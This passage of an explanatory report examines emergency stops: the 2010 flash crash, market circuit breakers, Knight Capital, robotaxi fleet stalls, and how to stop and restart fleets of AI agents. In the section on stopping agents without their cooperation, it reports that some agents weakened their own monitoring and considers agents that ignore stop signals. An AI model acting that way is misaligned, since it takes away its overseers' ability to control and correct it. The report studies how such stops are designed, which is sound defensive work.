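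Volume was a poor measure of demand because much of it came from the same few firms trading contracts with one another. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that set its selling rate by volume would have sold nearly eight times faster, although the number of buyers who wanted to keep the contracts had not grown.

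The program's own sales also counted as volume. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands *h* times in the next minute, including the first sale. The program then adds 0.09*h* times one minute's volume to the next minute's, so the feedback multiplier is *g* = 0.09*h*. If *h* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times what other traders would have produced alone. If *h* is 10, it settles at ten times that level, and if *h* is 12, it grows until the program runs out of contracts or something stops it. Nobody measured *h* on the day, but the feedback loop shows why a seemingly cautious limit of 9 per cent did not hold the selling down.

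By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, and at that pace it could have used up the remaining offers in 24 seconds. The price had fallen 5.1 per cent since 2:32. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic, an automatic function meant to prevent cascades of falling prices, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4 per cent in 23 minutes. Once buyers returned, the market absorbed the program's other 40,000 contracts, more than half of its order, while prices rose.

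The pause covered futures but not shares, and many individual shares kept falling. Some of the selling came from stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price drops to a set level. With few real buyers left, some sell orders traded against placeholder bids of one cent. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, had posted these bids only because they were required to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels.

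### What later studies dispute

CME, which owns the futures exchange, objected to the staff's emphasis on one order. In a reply reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME called the order a legitimate hedge and calculated that it made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of trading while the program ran. The seller, Waddell & Reed, argued in a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that the market normally absorbs such orders easily. Both companies had an interest in this view, and both compared the order with total volume, which the reselling had inflated. The order was huge relative to the remaining demand, since at 2:45 it had 40,000 contracts left to sell and there were bids for only 1,050.

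US authorities later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for part of the crash. He had been spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept large sell orders a few price steps from the market, and they made up 20 to 29 per cent of all waiting sell orders. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 New York time, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

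In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) doubt that the spoofing was decisive. They examined the futures order book (the list of waiting orders) millisecond by millisecond and found that imbalances far from the current price had little or no relation to later price movements. In their view, the unsettled market and the way Waddell & Reed's program sold are enough to explain the crash. They concede that the spoofing might have driven away some buyers if other firms' algorithms were searching for imbalances that far from the current price. Outside analysts cannot rule this out because they have no access to the algorithms.

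Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms were much more likely than market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before it moved. On a calm day this speeds up small price changes by a few milliseconds, but during a fall it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner. According to the abstract of the published study, quoted in Cameron's *The Flash Crash* (2017), the most active of these firms traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. An inspector who had watched one of their algorithms earlier that week would therefore have had little reason to object to it.

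Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen point to a break between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in different venues together by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen explains that this activity weakened before prices collapsed, and that the shares arbitrageurs left first were the first to crash. At the widest point, E-mini sellers were asking over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Yueshen estimates that this cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. He and Menkveld describe their evidence as "suggestive" in their *Management Science* paper, *The Flash Crash*. Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* also finds that the division of trading among many venues helps explain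 the extreme price movements.

The five-second pause may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed as the crash unfolded. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, then returned when they could see from the labels which prices were old. The pause may also have helped the feed to recover. Aldrich and colleagues present this finding as preliminary, but it makes the crash weaker evidence that a five-second pause is long enough.

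### Four layers of control

A limit on price movements can stop a fall whatever started it, so regulators could act without first establishing the cause. The present controls apply at four levels, from the individual trading firm to the whole market.

| Control | Quantity measured | Trigger | Who acts | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks inside the firm | Price, size and repetition of orders, and total exposure of each customer and of the firm | Limits that the firm chooses | The broker's system rejects the order | The firm corrects the order or approves a higher limit |
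| Throttles and kill switches | Messages per second from each member, or signs of a fault | Limits that the exchange chooses, or a request to stop | The exchange rejects messages or cancels waiting orders | The rate falls, or the exchange restores access |
| Price bands for each security | Price compared with the average of the last five minutes | 5 per cent for shares in large companies, if quotes stay at the band for 15 seconds | The listing exchange pauses trading on all venues | An auction after at least five minutes |
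| Market-wide halts | S&P 500 compared with the previous day's close | Falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent | All US stock exchanges stop | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day at 20 per cent |

The first layer comes from the SEC's market access rule. The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. It has to keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. SEC staff leave the amounts of the limits to each firm's "reasonable business judgment", Mondaq reports.

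This freedom lets a broker fit its limits to its business, but also set them so high that they never restrict trading. FINRA supervises US brokers, and its *Market Access Rule* guidance lists unreasonable thresholds among the failures it finds. The guidance also criticises firms that run separate control systems and never add up the results. For example, a customer with five connections, each limited to 1,000 messages a second, can send 900 through each. The customer passes every check, but the exchanges receive 4,500 messages a second.

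Exchanges have their own throttles. The European Union's 2017 technical standards for trading venues require each venue to cap the number of orders a member may send per second, but let the venue set the limit. They also require a kill switch that lets the venue cancel a member's waiting orders, for example when the member's system has failed and cannot cancel them. A throttle protects the exchange's computers and slows a runaway program, but a few very large orders can move a price without coming near the limit.

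Price bands, the third layer, address this. US exchanges use a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC made permanent in 2019. For most of the day, exchanges may not execute trades in a large company's shares at more than 5 per cent above or below their recent average price. The limit is 10 per cent for most other shares, and shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands. If the price reaches the edge of its band and stays there for 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading on every venue for five minutes. With a 5 per cent band, a share with a recent average of $39.98 could not have traded below $37.98, let alone at one cent. Because the band moves down with the average, it slows a sustained fall but does not prevent one.

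Futures have similar limits when the US stock market is closed. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, S&P 500 futures may not rise or fall more than 7 per cent overnight, and a move of more than 3.5 per cent within an hour triggers a two-minute pause. The exchange also has a faster control that pauses trading after sudden price movements. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains that the related options pause along with the future and stay paused for a few seconds after it resumes. Traders can enter, change and cancel ordinary orders during the pause, which gives them a chance to agree on a price before trading restarts.

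Market-wide halts are the last layer. All US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. These two halts apply only before 3:25 pm, because later there would be little time to reopen before the close. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

### Knight Capital and the checks inside a firm

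Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its servers ran old software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when the firm stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in place. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

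In July 2012 a Knight technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching the eighth server started Power Peg, which sent out small orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed a further $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

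Checking the price and size of each small order would have revealed little, because the error was in the total. Knight could have caught it by comparing the orders leaving the server with the customer orders coming in. The unwanted shares built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced that limit. If the $6.65 billion of positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a hard stop at the limit would have triggered within the first second. Knight relied instead on staff watching a screen that showed neither the limits nor any warning, and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

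Engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse by reactivating Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to an earlier version is the usual fallback for software, but here the earlier version contained the fault. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect from the market. Disconnecting would have stopped the losses before anyone understood the cause.

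An internal system sent 97 emails about a Power Peg error that morning before the market opened, but it had not been set up to send alerts, and nobody acted on the emails. Knight had reviewed its controls under the market access rule. SEC (2013), a press release on the $12 million penalty, explains that the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the order server malfunctioned. Testing the software before use might have revealed the fault, but a firm's internal checks are meant to catch the faults that testing misses.

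The later layers would have been a poor substitute. Price bands did not yet exist in August 2012, and even if they had, they would have acted on each stock separately, after Knight's orders had moved its price. Knight's orders would probably not have triggered a market-wide halt, because Knight was buying some shares while selling others and the effects on the index partly cancelled out.

### The evidence against halts

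When one exchange slows or halts trading in a share, orders can move to other exchanges and cause problems there. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange suspended automatic trading in a share whose price was moving too fast, so that market makers on the floor could look for buyers. Other exchanges kept trading the share and could bypass New York's slower quotes. On 6 May, some sell orders therefore went to venues with even fewer buyers. The joint staff report did not find that this rerouting played a dominant part in the crash, but it did show that a slowdown on one exchange cannot protect a share that trades on a dozen.

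Price bands solved that problem by stopping every venue together, but a different one appeared on 24 August 2015. Worries about China's economy led to heavy selling as the US market opened, and SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and hold a basket of investments. Dealers value a fund using the prices of the shares it holds. They could not do this reliably when some of those shares had halted or not yet opened, so they offered worse prices or stopped trading, which pushed the funds towards their own bands. The affected securities averaged 2.7 halts each, which means many halted again after reopening.

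The exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts. Other venues now have to wait for the listing exchange to reopen a security. If the reopening auction still has far more sellers than buyers, the listing exchange extends the pause and widens the range of prices it will accept. These changes deal with repeated halts in one security, but each security still has its own price band, so a shock to the whole market can halt hundreds of securities at different times.

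China's experience is the most serious evidence against market-wide halts. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The index fell through both thresholds that day. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent in a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 am. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four days.

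One explanation is that the threshold attracted the price, because traders who expect a halt and need to sell have a reason to sell first, which brings the halt closer. Subrahmanyam described this, now called the magnet effect, in a theoretical paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which traders disagree about the future. In the model, a breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they near the threshold, so the market is more likely to hit it.

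Evidence from real markets is less clear. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied intraday prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where shares could move no more than 7 per cent a day. Prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit, which is the one a crash would reach. In China the market was already falling for other reasons, including a weakening currency, so nobody can say how much of the fall the circuit breaker caused. The regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause but had done more harm than good.

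The best evidence that halts do not always draw prices towards the next threshold comes from March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on four days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13 per cent, on any of these days. On 16 March it closed 12 per cent down, without a final rush towards the threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and recommended keeping the thresholds. However, four halts are a small sample, and some members of the group had helped to write the rule they were reviewing.

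### Choosing what to measure and how long to stop

Price is a natural quantity to measure because it is public and a large movement is close to the harm itself, but it reacts late. By the time the futures pause began on 6 May 2010, buy orders had almost disappeared and prices in linked markets had diverged. Yueshen suggests that a measure of the gap between venues might give investors three to ten minutes' warning. Aldrich and colleagues' simulation suggests another measure, the ratio of fast traders who take existing offers to slower investors who trade on a company's prospects.

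A trader can easily distort a count of waiting orders, as Sarao's case shows. His orders made up more than a fifth of the sell side, and he cancelled almost all of them. If having too few buy orders relative to sell orders could halt the market, a spoofer could halt it at will. Moving the price usually requires making trades and risking money. Early warnings such as order counts are therefore better suited to alerting staff or tightening a throttle, and price is the better trigger for a full halt.

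How sensitive a halt should be depends on how much the measured quantity moves on an ordinary bad day. China's index had moved 5 per cent repeatedly in 2015, so a halt at that level was bound to come soon. China's two thresholds were also only 2 percentage points apart, so sellers returning after the first halt knew the market might close for the day at any moment. The American thresholds leave 6 points between the first halt and the second, which gives sellers less reason to rush but allows larger losses before trading halts.

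Warnings can be too sensitive as well. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a $444 billion order by mistake. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the system produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window that showed 18 at a time. Most were soft blocks, which the trader could and did override without reading them all. A hard block on the order's total value would have done more good than the warnings, but there was none. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that other controls stopped $255 billion, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell in portions over the rest of the day. The slow pace limited sales to $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

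Linked venues that trade the same product should usually halt together. In 2010, pausing futures while shares kept trading left the shares exposed, and slowing trading on one exchange did little when orders could go to others. Halts are harder to coordinate across related products, as the fund dealers found in 2015. If the shares stop trading but the fund doesn't, dealers have to guess the fund's value, but halting everything also prevents investors from hedging against a fall. CME halts options along with the future they depend on and restarts the future first, which is sensible because pricing the options requires the future's price. This works less well for a fund that holds hundreds of shares, because trading in the fund can't restart from a single price.

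The length of a pause should depend on who has to respond and what they need to find out. Five seconds may be enough for computers to cancel old orders and place new ones, and for traders already at their screens to notice that the market has stopped. It is too short for an investment committee to decide whether prices are a bargain, or for a data feed running 90 seconds late to catch up. A long halt also does harm, because people cannot sell when they need cash and uncertainty builds while there is no price. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by an auction, which collects orders and executes them together at one price. The auction matters as much as the pause, because it removes the advantage of being first when trading resumes.

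### What markets have that open networks of AI agents lack

Trading is unusually easy to halt because it passes through venues that can refuse it. US shares trade on many exchanges, but all of them follow the same price bands and receive the same signal to stop. On the open internet, agents can move to another website or message each other directly, so a pause at one service may only redirect them. This happened with sell orders in 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading and the orders went to other exchanges.

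Regulators can also find out who traded. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used identify the account behind every futures trade and which side started it. Under the market access rule, brokers may admit only customers they have approved, so someone is responsible for each order. Even so, the cause of the 2010 crash is still in dispute, partly because outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms. With unregistered AI agents, investigators might not even know how many were involved or whose they were.

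A share price summarises the actions of thousands of traders in one public number, and a rule can refer to that number without describing the traders' strategies. AI agents have no such common number, so their overseer needs a separate threshold for each of several measures. Agents are also harder to pause, because an agent may be halfway through a task when the signal to pause arrives, while an unfilled order can wait or be cancelled.

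Exchanges can also undo some of the harm. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40, so people who had sold Accenture for a cent got their shares back. But a trader who had bought at a cancelled price and already sold elsewhere could be left with a loss. It may be impossible to reverse an AI agent's actions if it has sent patient records to the wrong company or deleted the only copy of a file. Its operator can hold such actions in a queue for a few minutes before they take effect, but this also delays every legitimate one.

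## Stopping and restarting vehicles and AI agents safely

Stopping vehicles or software agents can itself cause harm, and the harm grows when many stop at once. Unlike an unfilled order in a trading halt, a stopped car still takes up part of the road. A software agent stopped partway through a task may have cancelled a customer's flight without booking the new one.

### When the whole fleet falls back together

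A robotaxi that cannot work out what to do usually stops and asks a person at the company for help. One car waiting at a junction for a minute delays a few drivers, but fifty cars doing this in one district block the junctions, the robotaxis behind them and the crews coming to move them.

A car's fallback state depends on a place to stop, a clear route there and someone to get the car moving again. One car can nearly always find these, but a fleet can run out because all three are limited. To check a fallback state, a company can assume that every car enters it in the same minute, then work out whether there are enough parking spaces, staff and battery charge.

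The engineering standard for automated driving uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car reaches when it can't continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for that state. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, falls short of that minimum. He also noticed in pictures from San Francisco that robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if their system treats each car as a separate case.

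### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

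In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic signals were dark from noon but that there were no notable problems until about 5 pm. The cars' requests for confirmation then rose far above their usual level, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car after the others. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

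The waiting cars affected other road users. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service prevents new trips but doesn't remove the cars already on the road.

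Emergency dispatchers trying to report the effects of the overload called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of that time on hold, once for nearly 53 minutes. The surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, of a later city hearing. SFMTA describes a warning sign six months earlier, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

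Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits the evidence, since it is sensible for one car to send a query as a precaution at a dark junction, but the company had not limited how many cars could do so at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. A Waymo director told the hearing in March 2026 that staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to send them at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This removes the cause of the December backlog, but one wrong marking could make every car in a region less cautious at the same time.

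State staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, then in August approved a large expansion of its service. San Diego's transit agency had objected that the cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power failure. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the review's scope, because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars can drive safely on public roads.

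### Illustration: 800 cars and 40 staff

In a hypothetical fleet, 800 cars share 40 remote staff, and each request takes one staff member one minute, so the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If every car asks once and the requests are spread evenly over 100 minutes, 8 arrive each minute and most of the staff are free. If all 800 cars ask at once, the queue takes 800 ÷ 40 = 20 minutes to clear, and the last car is stopped for the full 20 minutes.

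A fleet limit follows from the longest stop that the company is willing to allow. Let *S* be the number of staff, *h* the minutes that each request takes, and *W* the longest acceptable stop in minutes, including the help itself. The staff can complete *SW*/*h* requests in that time, so the number of cars waiting at once, *R*, has to satisfy

*R* ≤ *SW*/*h*

With a maximum stop of two minutes, the limit is 80 cars, a tenth of the fleet. If confusing conditions double the length of each request, the limit drops to 40.

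In a long power failure, cars also request help again at later junctions. The staff can help each of the 800 cars once every 20 minutes on average. If each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving, it spends the other 10 minutes waiting, so about 400 cars are stopped at any time. If each car needs help only after 25 minutes of driving, and requests are evenly spread, there is hardly any queue. A moderate rise in how often cars request help can therefore create a long queue where there was almost none, which may be why San Francisco's trouble came so suddenly after a calm afternoon.

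The company has to track the length of the queue and act before it is full, for example by sending no more cars into the dark area once 60 are waiting. It can also have cars pull over before they send a request, so that a long wait does less harm. Some staff should answer only the emergency hotline, and a car in front of an ambulance should go to the head of the queue. Smith suspects that poor sorting of requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

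### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute trip. His car stopped on an elevated ring road, customer service did not answer, and the car left the main carriageway only after its emergency help system responded.

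Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and the company's computers had probably failed. If so, the cars in Wuhan could not reach the company, whereas those in San Francisco could, but too few people were free to answer. A fallback that needs remote help fails in either case. Zhu thinks the cars should ideally be able to pull over.

Waymo's new blackout marking could not help on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered in San Francisco for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of its cars stalled, and more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Those cars could not have moved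 even if their software had selected the right action.

California's new emergency rules had taken effect three days earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The deadline covers only sending that instruction, and cars in gridlock cannot follow it, so officials have to give the order while the roads out are still clear.

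### The freeway ban of November 2026

A stop can also apply to one kind of road while the rest of a service keeps running. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. California's DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

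Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in every area where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Anderson (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that freeway rides were still suspended on 20 November. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles but has set no timetable.

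This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. It had stopped in May after several cars drove into closed construction sections (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The cars returned around the end of July, after a recall and a software update for closures and construction (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). About three months later they were in a construction zone again. A condition for restarting should therefore require not only that a repair is installed but also a specific result, such as a number of closures that the cars handle correctly with a specialist on board.

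### Designing a stop for AI agents

A hypothetical travel company has 1,000 AI agents that rebook customers after flight changes. Each task takes 10 minutes, so the fleet can complete 100 a minute. On a normal day, 50 tasks arrive each minute, which keeps about 500 agents busy at any time.

The company first needs a measurement to trigger the stop. It could compare refunds paid in the last ten minutes with the value of the flights that airlines have changed or cancelled, since a growing gap means it is paying refunds that those changes and cancellations don't justify. It should also watch the queue of cases waiting for human approval. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a failure of multi-agent systems, and the queue in San Francisco was a physical example.

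The next choice is how much to stop.

| Scope | Evidence that it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its results differ from those of similar agents | Does nothing about a fault that others share |
| One model version | Errors appear only in agents with that version | The remaining agents may not cope with the work |
| One task type | Errors appear in refunds, for example, whatever the model | Other tasks may depend on it |
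| All agents | The fault is in something they all use, or harm is growing and nobody knows why | Leaves the most unfinished work |

If 600 of the agents use a faulty new version, stopping them leaves 400, which can complete 40 tasks a minute while 50 arrive. The company would need people to handle the other 10 each minute or let a queue build up. When harm is growing quickly, it is safer to stop all the agents and then restart those found to be sound. Knight Capital's engineers instead tried to isolate the fault while trading continued, and removed the wrong software.

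A stop will interrupt about 500 tasks. An agent that has only looked up flights can abandon its task, but one that has cancelled a ticket without buying the replacement would leave a passenger stranded. The company can avoid much of this by making agents secure the new ticket before they cancel the old one, so that the passenger has a seat whenever the interruption comes. Where that order is impossible, the system should record each step as it happens, so that a person can finish the task.

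The stop can then block new tasks at once but give agents five minutes to complete a short list of closing actions before blocking those too. If the closing actions may be the problem, as with faulty refunds, the company skips the five minutes. The formula for robotaxis also applies to the people who finish the tasks that agents leave incomplete. If 100 stranded tasks take 6 minutes each and 20 people are on duty, the last customer waits half an hour.

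### Restarting in stages

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the fleet, but only a named person should be able to restart it, because an unnecessary stop loses some time, whereas a premature restart can repeat the original harm. That person should not be responsible for sales lost while the fleet is stopped. Before restarting it, they need to know what failed, what has changed and what evidence there is that the change works. The agents should not be able to lift the stop themselves.

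The company could restart 10 agents, then 100, then 500, then all of them. The rarer the fault, the longer each stage should last. Suppose the fault affects one task in 1,000 and each agent completes six tasks an hour. Ten agents would have only about a 6 per cent chance of encountering the fault in an hour. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 tasks, which 100 agents would complete in five hours.

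During those five hours, 50 customers arrive each minute and the agents serve 10, so another 12,000 join the queue. A company that has no other way to handle urgent cases will therefore be tempted to rush the restart. Small stages also miss faults that arise when agents interact, so someone has to check the fleet's total refunds and load at every increase.

The company also needs to limit how fast the agents work through the backlog. After a one-hour stop, 3,000 customers are waiting. If all the agents return at full speed, they send the airlines' booking systems twice the usual number of tasks for an hour. If those systems can handle only 75 tasks a minute, the company has to cap the fleet at that rate, and the queue takes two hours to clear.

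### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an automatic check runs every minute and wrongly stops the fleet once in every 10,000 checks. It runs 525,600 times a year, so the company can expect about 53 false stops a year. If each lasts an hour, they delay about 158,000 customers. If a real emergency occurs once a year, 53 of every 54 stops are false, and staff will learn to assume that the next one is too. With ten such checks, each watching a different quantity, the company could have more than 500 false stops a year.

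Requiring two bad readings in a row would reduce false stops from 53 a year to one in about 190 years if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because a broken sensor or a delayed data feed is likely to be wrong again a minute later. A second check that uses different data gives better protection. Waiting for another reading also delays necessary stops. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute.

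The company can accept more false alarms where they do little harm. It might respond to a doubtful reading by halving the rate of refunds or pausing one model version, but a full stop requires either stronger evidence or a quantity so far out of range that an innocent explanation is unlikely.

### Stopping agents without their cooperation

A stop message works only if the agent receives and obeys it. The agent may not do so if it is faulty, cut off or under an attacker's control, or if it treats the message as an obstacle to its task. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

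The stop should therefore act on something that the agent needs and cannot supply for itself. The travel company can keep the passwords for airline accounts and payments in a separate gateway, which carries out the agents' requests. When the gateway blocks their requests, no agent can buy a ticket or pay a refund. Agents must not be able to change the gateway, its logs or the checks that trigger a stop. Any helper that an agent starts must also go through the gateway.

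Permissions that expire every five minutes add protection if the company loses contact with an agent. They also mean that a fault in the service that renews them would stop all the agents. If the renewals were spread evenly, 200 permissions would expire each minute instead of 1,000 at once, leaving a little time to react.

Cars need a different arrangement, because cutting off a car's driving system in a live lane would recreate the scene in Wuhan. The car must keep enough control to leave the road, so it needs a way to pull over that works without the remote link and, as far as possible, without the software that has failed.

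### Central stops and stops held by each operator

An operator knows which of its agents have unfinished work, so it can usually stop them with less damage than an outsider could. But it sees only its own agents, like the manufacturers on the supplier portal, and it loses money while they are idle. A central body can watch the total across operators and doesn't lose sales when agents stop, although its authority may end at a border, as the DMV's did.

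A false central stop also sends every agent into its fallback state at once, and then they all have to restart. If ten operators of equal size each have 53 false stops a year, they lose as much working time as they would if one central check falsely stopped them all 53 times. But with separate checks, nine tenths of the agents usually keep working during a false stop.

A sensible division of work is for the central body to declare the stop and its scope, and for each operator to carry it out by a deadline. If the measured quantity does not fall in time, whoever controls the shared resource cuts off access to it. For agents from several travel companies, the airline would do this, since it can refuse them all. On the open internet, the owners of such resources may be the only ones able to stop the agents.

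California's emergency rules follow the first part of this pattern, since officials choose the area and the company moves its cars. KQED reports that a bill in Congress would create a similar national process and a 24-hour hotline. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, has asked the state to require companies to test their emergency plans with public agencies, on paper and, where necessary, on the road, and to revise the plans as their fleets grow.

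## Testing whether a fleet stays inside its envelope

An emergency drill can show whether a company can stop its fleet, but it doesn't show that the fleet will seldom need stopping. Evidence for that can come from mathematical proof, simulation or operating records.

### Promises between agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning proves that a group of agents is safe by combining guarantees about how each agent behaves. Each guarantee holds on the condition that the other agents meet theirs.

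Suppose a red robot and a blue robot share a warehouse doorway wide enough for only one. At each step a robot either enters (1) or waits (0), so the safe pairs of actions are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A robot that must be safe whatever the other does can only wait, so neither ever gets through. If the blue robot promises to wait, the red one can enter. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same three safe pairs to show that rules written for each agent alone can exclude the best safe behaviour, and that a promise can recover it. If both robots are busy, a fairer contract lets red enter only on odd steps and blue only on even ones.

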